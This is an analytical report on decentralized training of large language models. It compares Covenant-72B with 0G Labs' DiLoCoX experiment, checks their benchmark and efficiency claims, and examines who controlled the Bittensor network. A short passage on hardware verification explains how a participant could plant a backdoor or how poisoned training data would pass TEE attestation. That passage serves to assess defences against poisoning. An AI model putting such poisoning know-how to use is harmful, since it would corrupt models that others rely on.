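A well-funded laboratory could afford a conventional run to match Covenant-72B. At 40% of a B200's rated speed, the run would take about 148,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $500,000 at $3.40 per chip-hour. That is at most a third of the estimated rent for the decentralized run, which used its chips less efficiently. Training two eight-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens each would be cheaper, requiring about 3% of Covenant-72B's computation in total. This smaller test would not show whether the result holds at 72 billion parameters, but it would be far more informative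 than another comparison with Llama 2.

### The chat version

Covenant AI did the fine-tuning without the subnet's peers, so the chat version is only partly a product of permissionless training. The example conversations covered general chat, code, mathematics, science and tool use. Lidin and colleagues left out reasoning examples, in which a model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. The first stage used about 9.3 million conversations and a peak learning rate 24 times lower than in pre-training. The second stage allowed longer conversations and, like annealing, mixed in some ordinary web text (20%).

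On the seven earlier tests, the chat version scores within four points of K2's in either direction. The differences are larger on six additional tests, which mostly require written answers.

| Test | Task | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that software can check, such as a word limit | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
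| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems in words | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH | Solve a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions with up to ten options | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| MuSR | Draw conclusions from long stories, such as murder mysteries | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |

Covenant-72B-Chat is clearly the best of the three at following instructions and has the highest MATH score. It scores lower than K2-Chat on nine of the 13 tests, including GSM8K and BBH, where it trails by about 15 points. On MuSR, it scores slightly below the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which scored 40.2. Lidin and colleagues call its results competitive in most categories, which is fair for the seven earlier tests but too generous for reasoning.

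The model beats K2-Chat at competition mathematics but, oddly, loses to it at school arithmetic. Formatting may be part of the reason, because the GSM8K scoring counted a correct number in the wrong format as an error. The Llama 2 scores may also be too low, because Lidin and colleagues tested those models without their usual chat format, which did not work with the prompts.

These results are even weaker evidence about decentralized training than the base scores, because they also depend on each team's fine-tuning data. They do not show that fine-tuning preserved everything the base model had learned. The chat model's slightly higher MMLU score, 67.4 compared with 67.1, may not reflect an improvement, because its prompt contained five worked examples that the base model's did not. On HellaSwag, the score fell from 80.6 to 79.2 even with ten examples.

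Lidin and colleagues also published sample answers without correcting the errors. The model correctly added up the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and it wrote four bullet points within a set word limit. Its plan for moving out of an apartment was less sensible, because it advised photographing the furniture before taking it apart but put this step after loading the van. These examples give a feel for the model, but Lidin and colleagues selected them, so they are weak evidence of how often it makes such mistakes.

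Gradients, another Bittensor subnet, made a separate chat version from a checkpoint taken while pre-training was still under way. TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model* reported that the loss fell from 3.61 to 0.766 and that the maximum text length rose from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. It called the model "production-ready" but gave no benchmark scores. The drop in loss is hard to interpret without knowing the test text, and much of it may come from the model learning the chat format. The higher maximum length does not mean that the model uses longer text well. The chat version does show that another team could build on the public checkpoint. Gradients made this version available through Chutes, a third subnet.

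### Against the open models of late 2026

MMLU-Pro allows a rough comparison with current models. Covenant-72B-Chat scored 40.9, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 87.5 for the largest model in that open series at its highest reasoning setting. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested several much smaller models on 200 MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen3.5-4B, with about four billion parameters, scored 38.0 when it answered directly and 71.5 when it reasoned first. Qwen3.8-27B scored 56.5 and 83.0 in the same two settings.

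The prompts differed, which can change scores substantially. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 62.5 without reasoning in *General Decision Models*, but at least 83.0 in every mode in DeepSeek's own tests. The direct-answer scores may be too low for a fair comparison with Covenant-72B-Chat. If so, a current model with about one-eighteenth of Covenant's parameters may match or beat it even without reasoning.

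Most of the leading open models are also built differently, using a mixture of experts. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first in late 2026 in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in third place, has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion per token, less than a quarter as many as Covenant-72B. It accepts up to a million tokens of text, compared with about 8,000 for Covenant AI's chat version. Among models closer to Covenant-72B's size, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and InclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash-VL lead Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. Among other dense models, *K2 V2*, a newer 70-billion-parameter release, would be a better comparison than the original K2.

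More computing power explains only part of the gap. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about half the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That is about a third of what was used for Covenant-72B. A decentralized run of Covenant-72B's size could therefore produce a much better model with a current training recipe, if that recipe also works with infrequent, compressed updates.

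Outside assessments of Covenant-72B have relied on Covenant AI's own measurements. Clark repeated the published scores without running new tests, and said that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Independent testing would be straightforward because the weights are public and Lidin and colleagues list the exact versions of the software they used.

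## Checking 0G Labs' claim of an earlier 107-billion-parameter model

0G Labs is right that the 107-billion-parameter experiment came before Covenant-72B and involved a larger model. But the experiment was a short test of a training method. By a rough estimate, it covered 70 million tokens, compared with 1.1 trillion for Covenant-72B. The machines communicated over a network that software had slowed to imitate an internet connection. 0G Labs has published no model from the run. In March 2026 it promised to train the model again in public, but the two models it announced later that year are different and much smaller.

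### How DiLoCoX works

Each of Covenant AI's peers held the whole model, which required a machine with about 1.5 terabytes of chip memory. Qi and colleagues had Nvidia A800 chips with 40 gigabytes each, or 320 gigabytes per eight-chip machine. The parameters, gradients and AdamW averages of a 107-billion-parameter model take up about 1.7 terabytes at 32 bits per number, which is more than the combined memory of five of these machines.

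They therefore used pipeline parallelism, which puts successive groups of a model's layers on different chips. The first chip runs a piece of text through its layers, passes the result to the next chip and starts on another piece. To calculate the gradient, the chips pass data in the opposite order. Several pipelines, each with a complete copy of the model, work on different text. At the end of a round, each chip exchanges pseudo-gradients only with the chips that hold the same layers in the other copies.

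DiLoCoX keeps DiLoCo's inner and outer optimizers. In OpenDiLoCo, one chip per machine runs the outer optimizer and needs extra memory for it. In DiLoCoX, every chip runs both optimizers for its own layers, which spreads the memory use evenly.

Covenant-72B's peers stopped computing while they exchanged updates. DiLoCoX exchanges them in the background:

1. The copies finish round 1 and calculate their pseudo-gradients.
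2. They start round 2 at once. While they train, the network averages the pseudo-gradients from round 1.
3. At the end of round 2, they apply the average from round 1 to the shared model and begin to send the pseudo-gradients from round 2.

The chips never wait if an exchange takes no longer than a round, but every update arrives one round late. Qi and colleagues assume that this does little harm because pseudo-gradients change slowly from one round to the next. Covenant-72B would have gained at most 6% in speed from the same method, because its exchanges were reportedly short.

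The last part is compression, which starts with a low-rank approximation that replaces a large matrix with the product of two thinner ones. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, for example, has 67.1 million entries. At rank 2,048, the thinner matrices measure 8,192 × 2,048 and 2,048 × 8,192 and together have 33.6 million entries, half as many. The approximation is good if most rows of the original are combinations of the same limited set of patterns. DiLoCoX then rounds each entry to four bits and carries the errors over to the next round, as SparseLoCo does.

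Together with the long rounds, this gives the 1,000-fold reduction in traffic that Qi and colleagues report:

- Low-rank approximation: about 2×
- 4 bits per entry instead of 16: 4×
- One exchange every 125 inner steps: 125×
- 2 × 4 × 125 = 1,000

0G Labs writes that DiLoCoX compresses gradients 1,000-fold before sending them. But each message is only about eight times smaller than a 16-bit gradient, and the rest of the saving comes from sending messages less often.

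Qi and colleagues also considered sending only the largest entries, as SparseLoCo does. They rejected this method because it requires sending the entries' positions too and, unlike low-rank, four-bit messages, does not work with a standard all-reduce.

They expected gradients to become simpler as training goes on, so DiLoCoX lowers the rank over time and adjusts the length of the rounds to match. Their published rule for the number of inner steps H is:

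- H = H₁ × (r₁ − r) ÷ r₁

H₁ is the initial number of steps, r₁ the initial rank and r the current one. This formula cannot be what they intended. If the rank fell from 2,048 to 1,536, the message would shrink by a quarter, but the round would shrink from 125 steps to 31. If the rank had not fallen, the round would have no steps. If the factor were r ÷ r₁, the same fall in rank would shorten the round to 94 steps, in proportion to the message, so the software probably used that or something similar.

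### The experiment

The model was a modified version of Qwen1.5, a design from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qi and colleagues removed two of its 80 layers to save memory and trained it for 4,000 inner steps on 20 machines with eight A800s each. They trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million words from Wikipedia that researchers often use for small experiments. If the rounds kept their initial length of 125 steps, the copies exchanged updates 32 times, compared with about 6,190 times for Covenant-72B's peers.

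Qi and colleagues imitated a slow connection with Linux traffic control, a standard tool that limits a computer's network speed, which they set to one gigabit per second. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method copes with low bandwidth. But internet connections also have varying delays and sometimes fail, and they describe only a speed limit.

They applied the limit to the exchange between copies of the model, so traffic between pipeline stages apparently ran at full speed. The closest real equivalent would be a few data centers, each able to hold the whole model, with a slow link between them. This is realistic for a company like China Mobile, but very different from what 0G Labs described in 2025 in *Beyond Centralized Limits*, where contributors with "basic bandwidth and compute" can join.

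Qi and colleagues do not state how many copies they trained. Given the memory needs above, 20 machines could hold at most three. Covenant-72B's training averaged up to 20 updates per round, which is harder than averaging three. 0G Labs describes a setup with eight pipeline stages, but this matches the paper's illustration of a 32-chip system. With eight stages, each chip would hold 13.4 billion of the 107 billion parameters. The 16-bit parameters and gradients alone would need 54 gigabytes, more than the chip's 40.

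The table shows the results after 4,000 steps. CocktailSGD is an earlier compression method, and perplexity follows from the loss.

| Method | Final loss | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional all-reduce | 3.90 | 49 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 67 | 3,728 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 63 | 2,197 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 56 | 1,168 |
| CocktailSGD | 5.23 | 187 | 2,427 |

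DiLoCoX raises the loss by 0.30, which means about 26% less probability for the correct next token. That is a substantial drop in quality, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. 0G Labs describes it more accurately as a 7.7% higher loss. The gap might narrow in a longer run, because loss falls quickly early in training, when even a small delay produces a large difference in loss.

Both models were still poor at predicting text. Douillard and colleagues reached a perplexity of about 15 with a model of 150 million parameters. They used different text and probably a different tokenizer, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but one would expect a perplexity of 67 from a very large model that has barely started training. A perplexity this high also suggests that the team started from random parameters rather than from Alibaba's trained ones.

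Most of the increase in loss came from compression. Removing compression lowered the loss by 0.18, while removing the overlap lowered it by only 0.05. The overlap therefore seems worth using, since it made training 70% faster.

0G Labs cites a mathematical proof that the one-round delay does negligible harm, but the proof in the paper is weak support for this claim, and the measured difference of 0.05 is better evidence. The proof adds up errors from compression, drift between the copies and random noise, with no separate term for the delay. Its formula for the compression error is also wrong. The formula is 1 − (r ÷ d) × 2^(−q), where r is the rank, d the dimension and q the number of bits, so the error would grow as the rounding became more precise.

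The rival methods worked under unfavorable conditions. Their developers had used CocktailSGD for fine-tuning with up to 117-fold compression, and Qi and colleagues set it to 1,000-fold to match DiLoCoX. OpenDiLoCo ran out of memory on the large model, so they could compare it only on a 1.3-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Final loss, 1.3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Conventional all-reduce | 4.06 |
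| DiLoCoX | 4.27 |
| OpenDiLoCo | 5.37 |
| CocktailSGD | 5.79 |

Here OpenDiLoCo took 500 inner steps per round, so the whole run had only eight exchanges. Jaghouar and colleagues used equally long rounds on a model of similar size and found a loss gap of about 0.06 relative to conventional training, compared with 1.31 here. The short run probably explains much of the difference.

### What "357 times" measures

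The baseline for this figure is a conventional run that sends the full gradient over the slow link after every step. At 16 bits per entry, the gradient of a 107-billion-parameter model is 1,712 gigabits, which takes almost half an hour to send at one gigabit per second. Nobody would train a large model this way, so almost any method that reduces traffic would look impressive by comparison. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, DiLoCoX was 32 times as fast as all-reduce.

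Most of the gain comes from exchanging updates rarely, an idea that DiLoCoX took from DiLoCo. Without compression, DiLoCoX was already 112 times as fast as all-reduce. Compression multiplied that speed by 3.2.

CocktailSGD is a more useful comparison, because it was also built for slow networks. DiLoCoX was about 1.5 times as fast on both models and had a much lower loss. Qi and colleagues give the speed advantage on the large model as 1.35 times, but the speeds they report, 3,728 and 2,427 tokens per second, have a ratio of 1.54. 0G Labs lists CocktailSGD's speed as "N/A" in its table of these results, although the paper reports it.

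0G Labs originally compared DiLoCoX's 357-fold "communication efficiency" with SparseLoCo's 146-fold compression. These numbers aren't comparable, because the first is a ratio of training speeds and the second is the ratio between the sizes of a full and a compressed message. Compared with sending a 16-bit gradient after every step, DiLoCoX cuts total traffic 1,000-fold, and SparseLoCo cuts total upload traffic about 2,200-fold.

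DiLoCoX was also slow in absolute terms. With six operations per parameter and token, its speed corresponds to 15 trillion operations per second on each chip:

- 6 × 107 billion × 3,728 ÷ 160 ≈ 15 trillion

Nvidia rates the A800 at 312 trillion operations per second, so the chips ran at about 5% of their rated speed, compared with roughly a quarter in Covenant-72B's inner steps. At 40%, a good result for a data center, the same 160 chips would process about 31,000 tokens per second, eight times as many as with DiLoCoX. Small batches may be one reason for the low speed, because the later stages of a pipeline are idle at the start of each batch and the earlier stages are idle at the end.

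0G Labs' claim about cost is also hard to believe. MEXC reported that the framework could cut costs by about 95%, a figure that 0G Labs attributes to Forbes, but the paper contains no cost figures. If training takes eight times as many chip-hours, a 95% saving would require chips at less than 1% of the usual price.

### How much training the model received

Qi and colleagues do not report how many tokens each step covered, but their speeds allow an estimate. Suppose that every copy sent its 16-bit gradients over a single one-gigabit link and that computing time hardly mattered:

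- All-reduce: 1,712 seconds per step × 10.4 tokens per second ≈ 17,800 tokens
- DiLoCoX without compression: 1,712 ÷ 125 ≈ 13.7 seconds per step × 1,168 tokens per second ≈ 16,000 tokens

The two results agree well. At about 17,000 tokens per step, 4,000 steps cover roughly 70 million tokens, less than one pass through WikiText-103. The true token count would be lower if the machines divided the traffic among several links, and higher if they sent 32-bit entries. But even with ten times as many tokens, the run would have used less than a thousandth of the text used to train Covenant-72B. Training on 70 million tokens would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth of Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³.

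By this estimate, the DiLoCoX run took about five hours. The all-reduce run would have taken 79 days at the speed in the table, so the team probably trained that version over the full-speed network and measured its speed on the slow network separately. That would be legitimate, because network speed does not affect the loss.

Training on as much text as Covenant-72B would have taken years:

- 1.1 trillion tokens ÷ 3,728 tokens per second ≈ 295 million seconds, or about 9.4 years

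Covenant-72B's peers together processed between 90,000 and 140,000 tokens per second, depending on how long the run actually lasted. Better hardware accounts for much of the difference from DiLoCoX, since a B200 is rated about seven times as fast as an A800. Covenant's model was also a third smaller. A newer cluster could therefore run DiLoCoX much faster, but the 2025 experiment did not show that anyone could finish training a 107-billion-parameter model this way in a reasonable time.

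### The two methods and the two runs compared

SparseLoCo sends messages more often than DiLoCoX but uploads less than half as much data per parameter per inner step. A DiLoCoX message has about two bits per parameter and covers 125 inner steps, or 0.016 bits per parameter per step. A SparseLoCo message in Covenant-72B had 896 bits for every 4,096 parameters and covered 30 steps, or about 0.007 bits per parameter per step.

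A SparseLoCo peer's downloads, however, grow with every contributor. In an all-reduce, each machine's traffic levels off at twice the size of a message as more machines join.

| Bits per parameter and inner step | DiLoCoX | SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Upload with 2 copies | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Download with 2 copies | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Upload with 20 copies | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| Download with 20 copies | 0.030 | 0.139 |

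With 20 copies, SparseLoCo's downloads are more than four times as large as DiLoCoX's. But Covenant AI assumed connections that download about 4.5 times as fast as they upload. On such a connection, DiLoCoX's uploads would take about as long as SparseLoCo's downloads, so neither method would have a clear advantage.

Separate messages also let a validator test each update when strangers take part. In an all-reduce, most of what a machine receives is already a sum of several updates, so a harmful one is hard to identify. Qi and colleagues did not need to solve this problem because they controlled all the machines.

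The two runs differ far more than the methods do:

| | DiLoCoX experiment | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 107 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Training text | About 70 million tokens (estimate) | About 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Inner steps | 4,000 | About 185,700 |
| Chips | 160 A800s | About 195 B200s active on average (estimate) |
| Slow network | Simulated, 1 gigabit per second | Real internet connections |
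| Independent participants | None reported | At least 70 peer IDs |
| Benchmark scores | None | Published |
| Weights | Not released | Released |

0G Labs still has a reasonable case. The DiLoCoX paper appeared in June 2025, three months before Covenant AI started its run and nine months before the Covenant-72B report. It demonstrated training steps on a model almost 50% larger than Covenant-72B, using chips that could not have held the model under OpenDiLoCo. Splitting the model helps anyone who wants to train one too large for a single machine, and Covenant AI's method required every peer to have an expensive eight-chip machine. 0G Labs has also been open about the limits of the DiLoCoX run in a post that calls Covenant-72B "a genuine milestone".

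The claim becomes misleading when 0G Labs treats the experiment as a finished model. In an April 2026 interview with DL News, *0G Labs VP on making decentralised AI a public good*, company vice president Jake Salerno said that 0G was "the first mover by 9 months". That is fair for a framework that handles more than 100 billion parameters, but Covenant AI was first with an openly available model of Covenant-72B's size that strangers trained over the internet. "The largest decentralized AI model on record" is true only if a few hours of training on one organization's machines counts.

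A MEXC news report wrongly described the research as peer-reviewed because it was on arXiv, which does not peer-review the papers it hosts. 0G Labs wrote that it had trained the model on "standard 1 Gbps network connections" and disclosed only later in the post that the connections were simulated.

### The promised retraining

0G Labs' plan for a second run would have addressed most of these objections. MEXC reported that 0G would publish the weights, checkpoints and benchmark results at the end. According to BeInCrypto's *0G Retrains 107B Model in Public* (2026), the company intended to document each stage, including the sources of the data and the model's progress. 0G Labs also promised "open community participation", which the first run lacked.

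The retraining does not seem to have produced a finished model so far. Between June and August 2026, 0G Labs revised its post about DiLoCoX, replacing "communication efficiency" with the more accurate "training throughput". It still answered "Not yet" to the question of whether people could download the 107-billion-parameter model. When DL News asked about plans for 2026, Salerno mentioned a new product every week in April and several second-quarter goals, but not the retraining. The company's model announcements in May and December did not mention it either.

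0G Labs may not have abandoned the run, since training at this scale is slow. At the speed of the first experiment, 160 chips would have processed only about 80 billion tokens between late March and early December, 7% of Covenant-72B's total. But the company had promised to publish data and results during the run, so outsiders should be able to judge it before it ends.

### Hardware-based verification

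The retraining was also supposed to show a different way of dealing with dishonest participants. In a press release on 27 March, 0G Labs (2026) wrote that the run "uses TEE-backed verification throughout". A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of which code ran on which data.

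0G Labs' *If you can't verify the training, you can't trust the model* describes the design. Machines bid for a training job and carry it out inside TEEs, which produce an attestation for each step. Other machines check the attestation before applying an update. 0G's network then stores the checkpoints and a record of the whole process.

Attestation could close a gap in Gauntlet, which would probably miss a backdoor. If each attestation had to match an agreed program and agreed text, a peer could not plant a backdoor by secretly adding other text. But a TEE does not check whether the text is safe, so if an attacker has already put poisoned examples in the agreed data, the machines will train on them and still produce valid attestations. Like other forms of exact verification, attestation would also prevent participants from improving the training procedure.

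0G Labs acknowledges that only certain hardware qualifies and that users have to trust its manufacturers. It puts the slowdown at less than 10%, but reports no measurements from a training run. The technologies it lists, such as Intel SGX and AMD SEV, protect a machine's main processor, but training happens mostly on graphics chips, which need their own protection. Nvidia introduced full support for this with its H100 generation, which came after the A800's generation.

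The original experiment therefore provides no evidence about verified training, and Qi and colleagues do not mention TEEs. Yet Salerno and 0G Labs both present planned verification as if it had already happened. DL News quotes Salerno as calling DiLoCoX a model "built through verified decentralised training", and 0G Labs lists cryptographic proof as DiLoCoX's form of verification in its comparison with Covenant-72B.

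0G Labs also wrongly says that Bittensor's participants lose staked tokens for poor gradients. Gauntlet lowers those participants' scores but does not confiscate any staked tokens.

### The models 0G Labs released instead

In May 2026, 0G Labs' *0G's first proprietary AI model is live* (2026) announced 0GM-1.0, a mixture-of-experts model that has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. Anyone can download it under an Apache 2.0 license. Featherless AI, which hosts open models, dates the preview version to 27 April in its listing, *0GM-1.0-35B-A3B-0427* (2026).

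0GM-1.0 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which Alibaba had already trained. 0G Labs says so, but also writes that "pre-training and post-training" took place on its own network of rented chips. Alibaba did the original pre-training, so the phrase can refer at most to some additional training. The company compared the result with its base model and with Covenant-72B:

| Test | 0GM-1.0 | Qwen 3.6 (base) | Covenant-72B |
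|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.6 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 96.8 | 96.7 | 70.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 51.8 |

0GM-1.0 is far better than Covenant-72B, but nearly all of its lead comes from Alibaba's work. On MMLU-Pro, Alibaba's base model was already 34 points ahead, and 0G Labs added two points. The largest gain was on the AIME mathematics competition, where 0GM-1.0 answered four more of the 30 questions correctly than the base model did. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it gained about one question each.

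These scores provide little evidence about decentralized training. A single large machine can fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model, and 0G Labs does not report that separately owned machines exchanged updates over the internet. 0G Labs uses TEEs for 0GM-1.0 to protect users' prompts and prove where the answers came from, but it does not claim to have used them to verify the training.

On 3 December 2026, 0G Labs announced 0GM-2.0, also with 35 billion parameters. Riley (2026), in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, reports that the model can draw on up to 120 million tokens of earlier text by searching a built-in memory. The method comes from researchers at EverMind AI, who had tested it on models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 0G Labs' own tests of long-term memory, 0GM-2.0 beat Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on seven of ten benchmarks.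 The rival models searched the text through a shared external system. The method may be a useful advance, but it concerns how a model uses long texts, not how distant computers train one. According to Riley, 0G Labs next plans to apply the method to larger models.

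## Establishing who controlled the run

Covenant-72B's peers supplied the computing power and could join without approval, but controlled little else. Covenant AI chose the code, the training text and the schedule. One validator selected the contributors, and the Opentensor Foundation could use its three keys to change the underlying blockchain. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over who really ran the network. Its model is still available, but Subnet 3 now trains models by a different method, under Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves.

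### What was decentralized

| Question | Answer for Covenant-72B |
|---|---|
| Where were the chips? | At separate sites linked by the internet |
| Who owned or rented them? | The peers, under at least 70 IDs |
| Who could join? | Anyone with about eight B200 chips |
| Who chose the code and text? | Covenant AI |
| Who selected each round's contributors? | One validator, using Covenant AI's scoring rules |
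| Who set the rewards? | Covenant AI within the subnet, token traders and network rules above it |
| Who could change the blockchain? | The holders of three Opentensor Foundation keys |

The hardware was the most decentralized part of the run, though how widely it was spread is unclear. Lidin and colleagues describe the machines as geographically distributed but give no locations, so two peers could have rented chips in the same data center.

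### Code, text and contributors

A change to the training software, *v2.1.19* (joellidin, 2026), is an example of Covenant AI's control. The joellidin account, which presumably belongs to Joel Lidin, first author of the technical report, submitted and merged the change on 5 January 2026. The change moved miners and validators to the higher-quality text for annealing, specified which saved checkpoint the machines should start from, and set a new learning-rate schedule from round 6,100, where the technical report also places the start of annealing. The schedule provided for 550 rounds of declining learning rate, but annealing lasted only about 90, so the team apparently changed the plan again or stopped early.

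Peers could rewrite their own code, but Gauntlet would have lowered their scores for ignoring such a change. In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues present this pressure as useful because it lets the system "easily propagate various control mechanisms".

In the original design, the validator with the largest stake published the list of contributors and stored the checkpoints. It still stored the checkpoints in the 72-billion-parameter run, although Covenant AI added "or the most trustworthy one" without explaining who decides which validator that is. For the list of contributors, the technical report mentions only "the validator". The original arrangement therefore very probably carried over, even though Lidin and colleagues had suggested that later versions could decentralize both tasks.

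The operator with the largest stake could have excluded a peer or favored its own peers, even with far less than half of the total stake. The other validators influenced what peers earned, but not whose updates entered the model. Neither the technical report nor the progress report names the operator with the largest stake. Outsiders could have looked for abuse afterwards, because the peers' updates were public and time-stamped.

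Covenant AI also wrote the scoring rules and burned half of the miners' rewards. But it did not decide how much the subnet received in total. That depended on trading in the subnet's token, so anyone who held a lot of the token could affect every peer's income by selling it.

### Control of the blockchain

An administrator function called sudo can replace the Bittensor network's code or change its rules. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a documentation page from mid-2026, a group of three called the Triumvirate holds this power through a multisig, an account that requires signatures from several keys. All three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation, and token holders have no on-chain vote.

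Older Bittensor documentation describes a second check, a senate that had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. In April 2026, Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* still described a senate made up of the 12 validators with the most stake. Bittensor has since removed the senate from the software. It is unclear whether the senate had any real power during the Covenant-72B run, but the multisig was in place by February 2026, when TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reported on a plan to phase it out.

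When Steeves stepped down as the Foundation's chief executive that February, he conceded that the network was not fully decentralized. The Foundation still ran key machines and paid for infrastructure, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. He also said "Not much will change", because he would go on writing the blockchain's code and joining the same calls, as quoted in TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* (Const is Steeves' online name). His influence therefore can't be judged reliably from his formal title.

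The keyholders could not have altered Covenant-72B's parameters directly, because training took place off the blockchain. But they could have changed who got paid, who could register or who owned the subnet, and peers who lost their pay would probably have left.

### How concentrated stake and rewards are

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how evenly Bittensor's participants share stake and rewards. They used 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets then active, covering 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and 12 February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another company in decentralized AI, so they may have an interest in exposing Bittensor's weaknesses, but their data come from a public ledger. The table gives averages across subnets.

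| Measure | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% of wallets | 85% | 26% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all wallets have the same amount and close to 1 if one wallet has everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares. With seven equal holders the index is 0.14, and with 16 it is 0.06.

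In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake. These wallets could largely determine the subnet's rewards, because Yuma Consensus compares each validator's scores with a median weighted by stake. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

The figures for all wallets make the inequality look somewhat worse than it is. Most wallets belong to miners, who don't need a large stake to score well, so a small minority would naturally hold most of the stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 65% on average. A validator's stake can also include tokens delegated by other people, so ownership can be more widely spread than control. On the other hand, one person can own several wallets, so the figures may also understate the concentration.

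Lui and Sun found that miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake (about 0.50 to 0.80) than with their performance scores (0.10 to 0.30). They conclude that higher stake leads to higher rewards. But miners who earn more also have more to stake, so higher rewards may instead lead to higher stake. The performance scores also come from the validators, so they are not an independent measure of quality.

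The data end the day before Bittensor introduced its current token system and seven months before the Covenant-72B run began. They are good evidence that a few large holders dominated the network at that time, but only indirect evidence about Subnet 3 during the run. Under Gauntlet's rules, a validator could choose the contributors without a majority of the stake, as long as it had more than any other validator.

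### Covenant AI's exit

On the evening of 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on X that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie" and its governance "decentralization theatre", The Block reported. Dare's central charge was that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and changed the network whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of four hostile acts against Covenant AI. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves answered these accusations the next day.

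| Dare's accusation | Steeves' answer |
|---|---|
| He suspended rewards to Covenant AI's subnets | He had no power to do so and had only sold some of their tokens |
| He used large token sales to apply pressure | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |
| He took away Covenant AI's right to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability |
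| He deprecated Covenant AI's infrastructure | He did not know what this meant |

Steeves did not respond to the charge that he controlled the Triumvirate.

A website called Tao Papers appeared on the same day as Dare's statement and published what it said were internal documents from several whistleblowers. According to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers had approved them within minutes, without public discussion.

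Many people in the network sided with Steeves. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* describes many statements from other subnet owners rejecting Dare's account. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports a claim by one owner, known as Fish, that Steeves built the first version of Templar and gave it to Dare for free, along with startup funds. Steeves's co-authorship of the Gauntlet paper supports the claim that he was closely involved early on, but not the rest of Fish's account. The owners also had money at stake, since their own subnets' tokens depend on confidence in Bittensor.

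TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. The next day it was at about $262, down 22% from $338. TAO Daily put the losses across the subnets' tokens at more than $300 million. Steeves soon apologized to holders for their losses but still denied that the network was centralized, according to MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026).

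### What blockchain records can confirm

The blockchain records trades, payments and the keys that sign each upgrade. It cannot show why somebody sold tokens, what the signers discussed in private or what happened in a Discord channel.

The first two accusations partly overlap. Steeves said his sales affected the subnets' rewards in the same way as anyone else's. If so, as a large holder he could have reduced Covenant AI's income by selling, without any special power. His remark that the subnets were hardly running has some support. On 1 April, before the dispute became public, TAO Daily reported that Templar was burning 95% to 100% of its miners' rewards. But that would not have affected the owner's separate share, so it does not explain the loss of income that Dare alleged.

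Steeves' claim that he could not suspend rewards is plausible if he meant that he could not do so alone. The following month, Bittensor activated a new operation that cuts off rewards to chosen subnets, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week*. This operation would have been unnecessary if a simple switch had already existed. But the Triumvirate could have stopped the rewards by changing the software, so Steeves' denial does not answer Dare's main charge.

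The numbers in the Tao Papers can be partly checked against the ledger, which records which key signed first and how quickly the others followed, but not who was using the keys. Even if the count is right, one would expect a lead developer to submit most upgrades. A better test of the other two signers' independence is whether they ever refused one. Approval within minutes suggests a formality, unless they had reviewed the code beforehand.

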